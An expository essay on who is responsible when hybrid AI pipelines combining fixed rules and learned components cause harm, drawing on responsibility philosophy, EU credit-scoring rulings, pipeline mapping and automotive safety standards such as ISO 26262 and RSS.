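# Allocating responsibility in AI systems that combine fixed rules with learned components

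## What a hybrid pipeline is and what it means to be responsible for its choices

A hybrid pipeline is a decision system in which at least one stage follows written rules and at least one stage learned its behaviour from data. Driverless cars, medical dosing software and chatbots can all take this form. Anyone with access to the written rules can check whether the system followed them. The learned stage has no written rules to check, so the practical way to find out what it will do is to test it. Different firms often build the two kinds of stage, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a bad decision.

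In a typical dispute over responsibility, a rule layer (the stage that applies the written rules) approves several options, a trained model picks one of them, and somebody gets hurt. The maker of the rule layer correctly points out that the model could have picked another option. The maker of the model points out, also correctly, that it only picks from options the rule layer has approved.

Engineers combine fixed rules with learned components because neither can do the whole job. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car's camera. Nobody can write a full set of if-then rules for recognising a pedestrian, so designers train a model on examples. But the model might put the chance that an object is a person at 83% in one video frame and 26% in the next, even though a human viewer would see no difference between the two. One remedy is to limit the learned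 part to a narrow task and surround it with plausibility checks. This adds more components, and somebody has to be responsible for each of them.

### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a rule layer filters the possible actions, and a trained model, called the selector, picks one from those that remain, called the approved set. For example, when a car comes up behind a parked van, the rule layer discards any manoeuvre that would break the speed limit or cross a solid line. The selector then chooses between waiting and overtaking.

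The order can also be reversed, with a model proposing and a rule vetoing. In hospital software, for example, a trained model might propose an insulin dose and a written rule might block any dose above a ceiling set by doctors. The rule is a checker, a stage that can block what another stage proposes. Airliners use a similar arrangement, with a pilot in place of the model. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an Airbus flight computer, in its normal mode, overrides any pilot command that would stall the aircraft. That protection depends on working sensors, and anyone who relies on a veto like this needs to know when it switches off. On Air France Flight 447, in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the aircraft reverted to a mode without stall protection. The crew then flew it into a stall from which it never recovered, and all 228 people on board died.

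In the third arrangement, a language model drafts a reply and a classifier, which is also a trained model, scores the draft for harmfulness. A written rule then withholds any draft that scores above a threshold. That threshold may be all that is left of the written part of the pipeline. It is easy to overlook, but whoever set it decided how many harmless replies to block in order to stop harmful ones.

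In all three, a harmful output normally involves two stages, one that produced or picked it and another that let it through. Harm can also result when a rule forbids the safe action. If the rule against crossing a solid line keeps a car in the path of a skidding lorry, the selector never had the safe option, so any argument over responsibility is about the rule.

### Four firms and one collision

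Consider four invented firms.

- Firm R writes a vehicle's rule layer.
- Firm L trains the selector.
- Firm V buys both, assembles the vehicle and sells it under its own name.
- Firm O runs a fleet of these vehicles as taxis.

R and L are component suppliers, V is the integrator and O is the deployer. One of O's taxis comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped at the kerb. R's rule layer approves three manoeuvres, all legal on that road: wait, pass at 10 km/h, or pass at 40 km/h. L's selector picks the pass at 40 km/h, and the car hits a pedestrian who walks out from in front of the van. At 10 km/h, the car would have stopped in time.

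Suppose also that V had contracted R to exclude illegal manoeuvres and L to keep journey times short. Neither contract mentioned people hidden by parked vehicles. L's test team had seen the selector pass vans at speed in simulation but had told nobody at V.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The question of which firm is responsible for the pedestrian's injury has several meanings, because "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer goes through almost word by word in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because it was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it, though he said the winter storms were responsible. The courts held him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.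 *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI and attaches conditions to each sense. In the van collision, the senses do not all apply to the same firm.

Porter and colleagues set a low threshold for **causal responsibility**. An actor needs only to be *a* cause of the outcome, meaning a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for it. R's approval of the fast pass, L's pick and the pedestrian's step into the road are together enough for the collision. If either R's approval or L's pick were removed from this set, the remaining conditions would not be enough. Both stages are therefore causes, as are V's decision to connect them and O's decision to send the car down that street. A component can be a cause without having malfunctioned.

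Quantifying causation does not separate R from L. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe an earlier measure that gives each agent a score of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what other agents did, that would make this agent's action decisive. R's approval was already decisive, so N is 0 and R scores 1, as does L. The scores fall only when something else would have caused the collision anyway. If the brakes had also failed, badly enough to cause the collision at any speed, N would be 1 and R and L would each score a half. Douer and Meyer see limited use for the measure in system design, because it assesses one known past event, whereas a designer needs an average over future events.

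**Role responsibility** means the tasks and duties that come with a position. R's task was to exclude illegal manoeuvres, and L's was to keep journeys short. Both did their tasks, but no one had the task of dealing with hidden pedestrians. The duty to notice this omission falls most naturally to V, the only firm that saw both contracts. Porter and colleagues also ask whether a role conflicts with the holder's other duties. L's may, since the quickest way past a van is often the more dangerous one.

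**Legal responsibility** is liability to be punished or ordered to pay compensation. Depending on the country and the claim, it might fall on V as the seller of the vehicle or on O as its operator. A firm can be liable even if its managers did nothing. For example, if an employee in O's control room had carelessly authorised the pass, a court could make O pay for the employee's negligence. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, while Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, note that a party can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The two statements are consistent if the employee's act satisfies the causation condition, so a firm could still be liable for harm to which it did not itself causally contribute.

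**Moral responsibility** requires more. On Porter and colleagues' account, the actor must have been a cause of the outcome, been able to act otherwise and been in a position to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires that the actor fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. L's test team fits this description. R's engineers fit it less well because they had never seen the simulations. The software does not fit it at all, because Porter and colleagues allow an AI system to have tasks but not duties or liability. An inquiry therefore cannot stop at finding that the selector made the choice.

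### Too many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to assign responsibility to any one of them. The same problem arises in AI supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Widder and Nafus's interviews with engineers to describe how people in a modular chain answer only for the component they control. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly redirect the blame.

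Sometimes the redirection is partly fair. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and stay hidden until somebody uses the system. The van collision is close to this, since either a stricter list from R or a cautious selector from L would have prevented the harm.

Thompson's later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), is about failures in large organisations, but it addresses excuses like those of L and R. L's excuse is that it chose only among approved options. Officials make the same plea when they say they had no choice. Thompson replies that a narrow range of alternatives does not remove the chooser's responsibility, though it does oblige us to say which alternatives were realistically open. The selector had two safer ones. R's excuse is that it could not know what the selector would pick.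 Thompson holds executives responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they did not foresee the specific one. By that standard, a firm that gives a trained model a list of options should expect it to pick any of them sooner or later.

Thompson was writing about individuals inside organisations, so applying the argument to firms extends it, but it still weakens both excuses. A problem remains because, as Thompson concedes, the faults of individuals can add up to less than the harm their organisation did. To address this, Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance whose specific job is to watch the structure and correct it. They should be independent and also know the organisation from the inside, and Thompson admits that these two requirements are in tension.

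### The responsibility gap

Another worry is that nobody deserves the blame, even after we work out who did what. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the maker is responsible for departures from the specification and the operator is responsible for the rest. But suppose a Mars rover stores images of the ground it has crossed, learns from them which terrain is easy, and then drives into a hole without being commanded to. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly coded, and that the rover acted on data it gathered after landing. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept that no one has enough control to be responsible for some of their actions.

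The argument depends heavily on machines that keep learning in use. If L froze the selector before delivery, L could test the same model that went on the road. Matthias's fallback argument is that nobody can read a neural network like a list of rules, and that good test statistics do not rule out a particular error. That is true, but brake pad suppliers cannot rule out a particular failure either, and we do not usually excuse them for that reason. L's own team had also watched the selector do the dangerous thing. Even Matthias accepts that the maker of a learning lift might have to answer for selling it without a proper warning.

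In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply that there are at least four gaps, and that systems that do not learn can also produce them. Their culpability gap is the one Matthias described. Two others concern explanation. A doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis that rests on an opaque system, and a public agency may be unable to explain a decision to citizens. The fourth is a gap in active responsibility, where people do not see, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm. Their example involves a driver, a car from manufacturer X, digital systems from company Y and machine learning from company Z, which are nearly the same parties as in the van collision. The failure between R, L and V looks mostly like a gap in active responsibility, and a better contract could have closed it.

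Some philosophers doubt that there is much of a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller, who observe that bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. The reply is that engineers know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but its meaning for AI is still disputed. This seems right. It also suggests that firms and regulators should work on agreeing on a standard of care, which they can do without first settling the philosophy.

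Compensation is a separate matter. Burton and colleagues distinguish the responsibility gap from a liability gap, in which the injured person is left to bear the loss. A legislature can close a liability gap by requiring someone to pay, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

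In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo whose own automatic braking would probably have stopped it in time, but that braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Turning it off was an integrator's decision, of the kind V makes. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver was negligent. Yet only she was held criminally liable. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

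Certification can also push blame onto the human. Under the American rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly so long as the pilot gets a specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes the problem, no certificate covers it, and only the human can be found at fault. O's remote supervisor, with two seconds' warning before the van, would be in that position. Using a mathematical model of automated weapons, Douer and Meyer found that the human's causal share of the outcome is often low even when the human has major functions.

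Elish's evidence is mostly press coverage and accident reports, and she does not think the pattern is universal. One exception is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to its manufacturer, and months of inquiry had come before the publicity.

### The order of work

R and L can avoid most of their dispute if someone does some routine work early. The first step is to map the pipeline and identify which stage actually makes the choice, since real vehicle architectures have more stages than this example. V can then use the map to divide the safety requirements between the rule layer and the selector, and to assign responsibility for handling the hidden pedestrian. Next, V writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use, and models role responsibility so that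 a named party is responsible for each claim. The firms also agree which of them answers to the regulator before the vehicle carries any passengers.

From then on, the vehicle has to record what each stage received and what it passed on. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists the inability to trace a causal chain back through the system among the conditions that defeat accountability for AI. If the approved set and the selector's pick aren't recorded, R and L can contradict each other indefinitely. These records let investigators trace the cause of a collision, so that the firms, their insurers or a court can work out who compensates the pedestrian.

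## Mapping the pipeline and finding the stage that makes the choice

A map of a pipeline is a table with a column for each stage and a row for each fact people will want to know about that stage after an accident. The integrator has to draw it up because no other firm sees all the contracts. The integrator can start by following one input, such as a camera frame, from the sensor to the brakes and listing every program, settings file and person that could change what the vehicle does. The integrator then answers seven questions about each stage.

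1. Who specified it? The firm that wrote a requirement is often a different firm from the one that met it. V asked L for short journeys, so V shares the responsibility for a selector that hurries.
2. Who built it? For a learned stage, the answer includes whoever chose the training data.
3. Who can change it? A supplier may be able to retrain a model after the sale, and a deployer may be able to edit a setting.
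4. What does it receive? The entry should mark any input that comes from a learned component.
5. What can it refuse? Some stages can block an option, while others can only rank the options or pass them on.
6. What does the next stage assume about its output? Only the engineers who built the next stage can answer this.
7. What happens when no option passes? The car still has to do something.

Four developers of driving systems have published descriptions that answer some of these questions and leave others open.

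### Rules that depend on learned perception

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, separates proposing trajectories from ranking them. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes software that proposes many trajectories, scores each one, starts to follow the best and repeats the process many times a second. Rules apply at both steps. The proposer generates only trajectories that a truck could physically drive. Stricter requirements apply during ranking. For example, the truck may not avoid one collision by causing another.

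Most of the ranking is learned, however. Aurora fits a scoring function that makes expert drivers' behavior the most probable choice, and annotators label simulated situations too rare for the experts to have met. Urmson (2024) explains in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* that engineers write the traffic code's hard rules, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants, or conditions that must always hold. The software learns the rest from expert drivers. The ranker therefore needs two columns on a map, one for the invariants and one for the learned scoring, because different people specify them and changing them takes different kinds of work.

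Bagnell remarks that engineers can write an invariant like "don't depart the roadway" only if the system has a meaningful notion of "roadway". That notion comes from the system's internal predictions about the scene. If those predictions put the edge of the road half a metre too far to the right, the truck can leave the road while satisfying the invariant, and an investigator who reads only the invariant will find nothing wrong with it.

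An older research system shows the same dependency in more detail. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) puts a rule-based fallback layer behind a planner that learned from 300 hours of expert driving. The planner produces one trajectory, and the fallback layer checks whether the car can physically follow it, whether it obeys traffic rules such as stopping at a red light, and whether it comes too close to where other road users are likely to be. If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. If it fails, the layer generates alternatives that keep the car's speed, keep its distance or make an emergency stop, and runs the same checks on them. The car then follows the passing alternative closest to the planner's original trajectory.

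In simulation, the fallback layer cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per thousand miles. But its collision check compares the car's plan with the positions that a separate prediction module expects other road users to occupy, so its accuracy depends on those predictions. In one simulated failure, the car was already near the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory did not leave a comfortable gap. Vitelli and colleagues give two main reasons why the layer failed to catch some planner failures. It had no rule limiting how close the car could come to a lane boundary, and it did not fully allow for uncertainty in the predictions. A map of the pipeline would assign the missing rule to whoever specified the fallback layer, and the poor allowance for uncertainty to both them and the team that built the prediction module.

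The trucking company Torc has moved the boundary between rules and learning. In its account, the systems of the mid-2010s fed learned perception into hand-written prediction and planning, and a misplaced construction cone could make them fail. The design it introduced in 2025 uses learned modules for perception, prediction and planning, with "deterministic, rule-based guardrails" around them. Engineers can inspect what each module passes to the next, which makes the fourth question much easier to answer. Torc does not say where in the sequence the guardrails act, what they can block or what the truck does after a block. Torc supplies the software, Flex provides a computer built around Nvidia hardware, and Daimler Truck makes the chassis. To complete the map, a fleet operator would need to ask Torc, and probably the other firms, the remaining questions.

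### Checkers that are themselves learned

Waymo's driverless taxis have a separate stage that checks the driving model's output. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a Waymo post from August 2026, describes this stage as an onboard validation layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties, even though its job sounds like one for fixed rules.

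The limits may well be written rules, but the judgement that a trajectory breaks one of them seems to come at least partly from training. Anyone can check a written speed limit by reading it, but it takes testing to find out how reliably a learned stage recognises a violation. The map should therefore record how a stage works rather than rely on its name, because a buyer whose contract calls a learned stage "the rules" may see no need to test it.

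Waymo also calls the layer independent, but it may not be fully independent. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a design in which one component of a large shared model generates the vehicle's trajectories and also produces signals for validating them. This does not prove that the driving model and its checker make the same mistakes on the road, since the onboard layer may have other sources of information. But an integrator should find out what information the checker receives and where it comes from, because the two stages' combined failure rate depends on it.

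Some developers try to do without separate stages. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are working on end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. A map of a pure end-to-end system would have a single column. Urmson, of Aurora, doubts that such systems stay pure and expects their engineers to patch bits of code onto the output, for instance to make a car stop fully at stop signs when it learned from humans who tend to roll through them. Each patch is a small rule layer and needs an owner. Aurora competes with these firms, so his prediction deserves some skepticism, but it is easy to check.

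### Which stage decides

Listing the stages of a pipeline does not show which one made the choice. European courts have had to answer a similar question about credit scores, in a dispute where two firms each said the other had made the decision.

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to lenders. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman called OQ in the court papers, the lender refused her a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, which is close to R's excuse in the van collision that it only supplied the options.

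The case concerned Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover a calculated probability, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. It also found that the effect on OQ was significant, because the German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Calculating the score therefore already counts as the decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

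The CJEU also considered what would follow if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation because it would have decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it generally does not have the information. The van collision has the same pattern. L had seen the selector pass vans at speed, while V, which put the selector into the car, had not.

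As an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, whether the score is a decision depends on a finding of fact about how lenders use it. If one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and another interviews all such applicants and refuses 40 of every 100, the same score from the same agency would probably count as the decision at the first bank and as one piece of evidence at the second. The first bank could still be responsible, since the CJEU left open the possibility that a lender's refusal is also an automated decision, in which case both stages would be making decisions.

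Later rulings have refined the test. In an Austrian case, a mobile phone operator turned down a customer because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost 10 euros a month, according to cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain*. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, states that the customer is entitled to enough explanation to understand and challenge the decision. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims trade secrecy, an authority or court can see the information and weigh the competing interests.

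Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), then required a finding about the individual case. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and a poor score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by instalments. A lower court upheld an order that the agency explain itself, because scores were a decisive factor in how such companies treated customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that anyone took a particular decision about this man, and the mere possibility was not enough.

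Claimants would struggle to meet that requirement if they had to prove what happened inside a bank, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice has eased the problem. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how rejected applicants used to go back and forth between the bank, which blamed the credit agency SCHUFA, and SCHUFA, which said the bank had decided. Under rulings of 21 October 2026, if SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows closely, the courts presume that the score caused the refusal. In an earlier judgment, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth had instead presumed that a firm that pays for a score lets it shape its decision, unless someone showed otherwise.

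The October rulings were only a partial win for consumers. SCHUFA won all four appeals, as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, and a court in Dresden must now examine each score separately. Where a score did decide the outcome, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. Hubrig objects that people get this explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. That is a fair complaint about a right to information, and a good reason for an integrator to map its pipeline before anyone is harmed.

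German law has since made it easier to score people lawfully. A new provision, § 37a BDSG, took effect on 20 November 2026. In *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, treats it as a further exception to the ban in Article 22. Such an exception makes sense only if a score can be an automated decision, so the test for who decided still matters.

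All of this is data protection law, and a court hearing the pedestrian's claim would apply other rules. But the same reasoning can be applied to a pipeline by measuring how often the final action follows a stage's output. SafetyNet reports that, over more than 150 miles of driving in San Francisco with human safety drivers on board, the fallback layer had control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The car followed the learned planner's trajectory for the remaining 92.1%. Even during the 7.9%, the planner had some influence, because the car followed the alternative that passed the safety checks and was closest to the planner's rejected trajectory.

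An average like this should not decide a particular case, and the Austrian court's point applies directly here. The 7.9% probably included many of the most dangerous moments. To find out which stage chose the manoeuvre that injured someone, an investigator needs to know what each stage did in that second, especially how many options the rule layer approved. If it approved three, the selector made the choice, but if it approved only one, the rule layer in effect made it.

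### Settings that nobody owns

Numbers and defaults are the entries most likely to be missing from a map, because engineers tend not to think of them as stages. The disabled automatic braking in Uber's test car was one such setting, and a diagram of the learned driving software would not have included it. An integrator can catch these settings by reading the settings files line by line and asking who chose each value and why.

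Thresholds need the same treatment, and the reason for a threshold matters as much as the number. Vitelli and colleagues took their limits on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from tests with real vehicles, but typically used stricter limits to keep passengers comfortable. These limits are part of a safety check that the fallback alternatives must also pass. If that description is read literally, a limit chosen for comfort could rule out the hardest emergency braking. Whoever tightens such a limit is making a safety decision, even if their job is ride quality. Similarly, when a bank refuses everyone below a certain credit score, the bank chose that cutoff, not the credit agency.

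Fallback behaviour is the easiest to forget because it rarely runs. SafetyNet's fallback layer checks an emergency stop among other alternatives, but Vitelli and colleagues do not say what the car does if they all fail. In a research car, a safety driver can take over. A driverless taxi needs a specified response, and stopping is not always safe, for example on a level crossing. In the SafetyNet simulations, the fallback layer's caution also raised the number of times the car fell well behind the human driver's pace from 213.9 to 277.0 per thousand miles, which the researchers accepted as a necessary trade-off. In a commercial vehicle, a named person at the integrator should make that trade-off and sign for it.

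An accurate map can also become wrong when a supplier updates a component. If V installs a new perception model that draws the edge of the road differently, R's rules will permit different manoeuvres even though R has not changed them. V should therefore recheck the map after any change to a learned stage, including the columns for stages that did not change.

### The map for Firms R, L, V and O

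Suppose V now maps its taxi's pipeline, some months later than it should have, and finds five stages. V built the perception software and a small program that generates possible manoeuvres and sends them to R's rule layer. O employs remote supervisors who can stop a car.

| | Perception | Option generator | Rule layer | Selector | Remote supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who specified it | V | Nobody in writing | V: exclude illegal manoeuvres | V: keep journeys short | O |
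| Who built it | V | V | R | L | O |
| Who can change it | V, by retraining | V | R; V can edit settings | L, by retraining | O |
| What it receives | Sensor data | Objects from perception; road map | Possible manoeuvres; objects from perception | Approved set; objects from perception | Alerts and video from the car |
| What it can refuse | Nothing | Nothing, but it can leave options out | Illegal manoeuvres | Nothing; it must pick one | The selector's pick, if there is time |
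| What the next stage assumes | The list of objects is complete | At least one option is safe | Every approved manoeuvre is safe | The pick is final unless a supervisor steps in | The car will obey |
| What happens if no option passes | Does not apply | Does not apply | It sends an empty list | It repeats its last pick | No alert reaches the supervisor |

The worst entry is in the rule layer's column. L's engineers assumed that every manoeuvre on R's list was safe, but R guaranteed only that each was legal. A legal but unsafe manoeuvre injured the pedestrian.

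The perception column has a related problem. The van hid the pedestrian from the cameras, so the pedestrian was missing from the list of objects, and both R's rules and L's selector treated the space behind the van as empty. A better pedestrian detector would not have helped. Someone would have had to require the car to slow down near spaces its cameras could not view.

V also learns why the selector had only two speeds for passing the van. An engineer at V had typed 10 and 40 km/h into the option generator for a demonstration, and the values were never changed, so the selector could not choose to pass at 20 km/h. The map should include this setting and name someone who can justify it.

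The bottom row shows a danger that played no part in this collision. If R's rules reject every option, the selector receives an empty list and repeats its last pick, so a car that was passing a van would keep passing it. R's engineers had assumed that an empty list would make the car stop, and L's engineers had never tested one.

In the collision, L's selector made the choice, because R's rule layer had left it several options and O's supervisor had no time to step in. That answer applies only to this event. To find out what happens more generally, V can replay its recorded journeys and count how often the approved set held several options, one option or none. L's selector chooses when there are several options, R's rules leave no choice when there is one, and the car relies on a default that nobody specified when there are none. Until V has agreed an owner for that default and for the option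 generator's speeds, V is responsible for both, because it assembled the pipeline and sells the car.

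## Dividing safety requirements between the rule layer and the learned component

V's map showed that nobody had the job of protecting people hidden by parked vehicles. V can therefore require that the car never pass a parked vehicle too fast to stop for someone who steps out. V then has to decide how much of this requirement falls on R's rule layer, how much on L's selector, and what evidence each firm must provide.

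Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, suggest sorting driving tasks by how far engineers can specify the right behaviour in advance and how easily they can measure the result. Engineers can specify a stop at a stop sign, so a written rule suits it. Merging into traffic suits training because it is hard to specify but easy to judge by its outcome. Some tasks need both, and passing a parked van seems to be one of them. An engineer can write a speed limit for the pass, but not a rule for every street where it might happen.

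### Integrity levels and the condition of independence

Carmakers have a standard method for splitting such a requirement, set out in ISO 26262, the industry's main functional safety standard, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers score each hazardous event for exposure (how often the car is in that situation, from 0 to 4), severity (from 0 to 3) and controllability (how hard it is for the driver to avoid harm, also from 0 to 3). As Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, they then add the scores. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. An event with a lower total, or with a zero for any score, needs only ordinary quality management.

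Suppose the brakes fail to respond while O's taxi is passing a parked van. Taxis pass vans constantly (4), the failure could kill someone (3) and there is no driver to intervene (3), so the event gets level D. With an attentive driver, the controllability score might fall to 1, which would lower the level to B. Schildbach expects driverless cars to generally score 3 for controllability, so most of their requirements are at high levels.

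A requirement derived from another normally inherits its safety integrity level. The exception is decomposition, which lets engineers develop two elements to lower levels if each can meet the original requirement alone and they are sufficiently independent. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) describes a version that suits hybrid pipelines, in which a simple "safety cage" is assigned a high level and the complex control function inside it needs only ordinary quality management. This appeals to sellers of trained models because safety goals are hard to verify for machine learning.

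V cannot currently put R's rule layer at level D and leave L's selector to ordinary quality management. R's layer checks only legality, so it could not have protected the pedestrian on its own, and both stages rely on the same list of objects from V's perception software. Sari and Reuss (2019) explain in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* that redundant requirements each keep the original level unless the elements are sufficiently independent. L would then have to develop its selector to level D.

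Engineers test for independence with a dependent failure analysis, which exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* describes as a check on whether a single event or cause could violate a safety goal. When two programs share a computer, ISO 26262 requires engineers either to protect each program's memory, timing and messages from the other or to develop everything on that computer to the highest level involved. The analysis can easily be too narrow, because those protections stop L's code from corrupting R's but don't help when both programs correctly receive the same wrong list of objects. Sari and Reuss propose extending the analysis to shortcomings of sensors and perception algorithms, which the taxi would need.

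### Harm without a malfunction

Even a perfect decomposition under ISO 26262 would not have addressed the van collision, because nothing in the taxi malfunctioned. The standard excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken (ISO, 2018). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* points out that a vehicle with flawless hardware and bug-free code can still crash if its driving logic is bad (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017).

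Two later documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, cover this kind of harm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises ISO 21448 as a framework for avoiding unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. Examples include a camera that cannot see behind a van and a trained model that works as built but misses a pedestrian in dark clothing. ISO 21448 calls for measures during design and testing, and after the car is on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for elements that use AI, and gives guidance on arguing that they are safe.

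For V, this means asking what happens if each stage breaks, and what happens if it works exactly as built but can't handle the situation. The second question applies to rule-based stages as well as learned ones. R's rule layer worked as specified and approved a dangerous pass, so it had an insufficiency too.

### A doer and a checker

Designers usually divide a safety requirement between a learned component and a rule layer using the doer/checker pattern. The doer, often a trained planner, proposes an action, and the checker approves or rejects it. A car in traffic can't simply switch off after a rejection, so many designs add a fallback that takes over. According to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*, a working group on safety architectures found that the most suitable designs for highly automated driving combine all three parts. The group also named keeping the parts sufficiently independent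 as a key challenge.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes a similar design, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may use machine learning, is designed for comfort and progress as well as safety. A baseline controller follows a simple rule that engineers can verify. A decision module switches between them according to the state of the vehicle. The safety argument then depends on the baseline controller and the decision module, which has to switch while the baseline controller can still recover. Whoever sets the switching point is therefore responsible for a large part of the safety requirement.

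These designs are attractive mainly because they need less evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that supporting a claim of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that changing a single line of planning code would mean starting again. With a checker, V can try to combine two modest claims, each of which it can test.

Engineers try to keep machine learning out of the checker so that its claim stays testable. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) limits the learned part of its example to a sensor, because learning inside the checkers might make their behaviour unverifiable. But such a checker still depends on learned perception. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a classic runtime monitor is unlikely to have all the properties a self-driving car needs from it. The paper proposes that the controller instead submit a certificate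 that its action is safe, which a small monitor then checks. The researchers tried this on a race car, for obstacle detection with lidar, a laser-based sensor. In V, this design would move work from R to L, because L would have to supply evidence with every pick.

### A rule layer that states its assumptions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to formalize the legal duty of care. RSS turns five common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and taking care where visibility is limited, into formulas, and its assumptions are unusually explicit. It does not depend on how the rest of the car works, so it can be wrapped around a learned planner. Mobileye's *Driving Policy* says the company trains its driving decisions with reinforcement learning because it considers driving too complex for hand-written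 rules.

The simplest formula gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. In plain letters, it is:

d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2·b) − w² / (2·B)

Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed and t is the rear car's response time. Each term is a distance, and if the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

- v·t is how far the rear car travels at its current speed before it responds.
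- ½·a·t² is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates during that time at a, the highest acceleration the model allows.
- (v + a·t)² / (2·b) is its stopping distance from the speed it has then reached, if it brakes at b, the weakest braking the model allows.
- w² / (2·B) is how far the front car travels if it brakes at B, the hardest braking the model expects. The formula subtracts this because the front car keeps moving while it stops.

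If two cars are both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the first three terms are 10, 0.25 and 55.1 metres. The fourth, which is subtracted, is 25 metres, so the rear car needs a gap of 40.4 metres.

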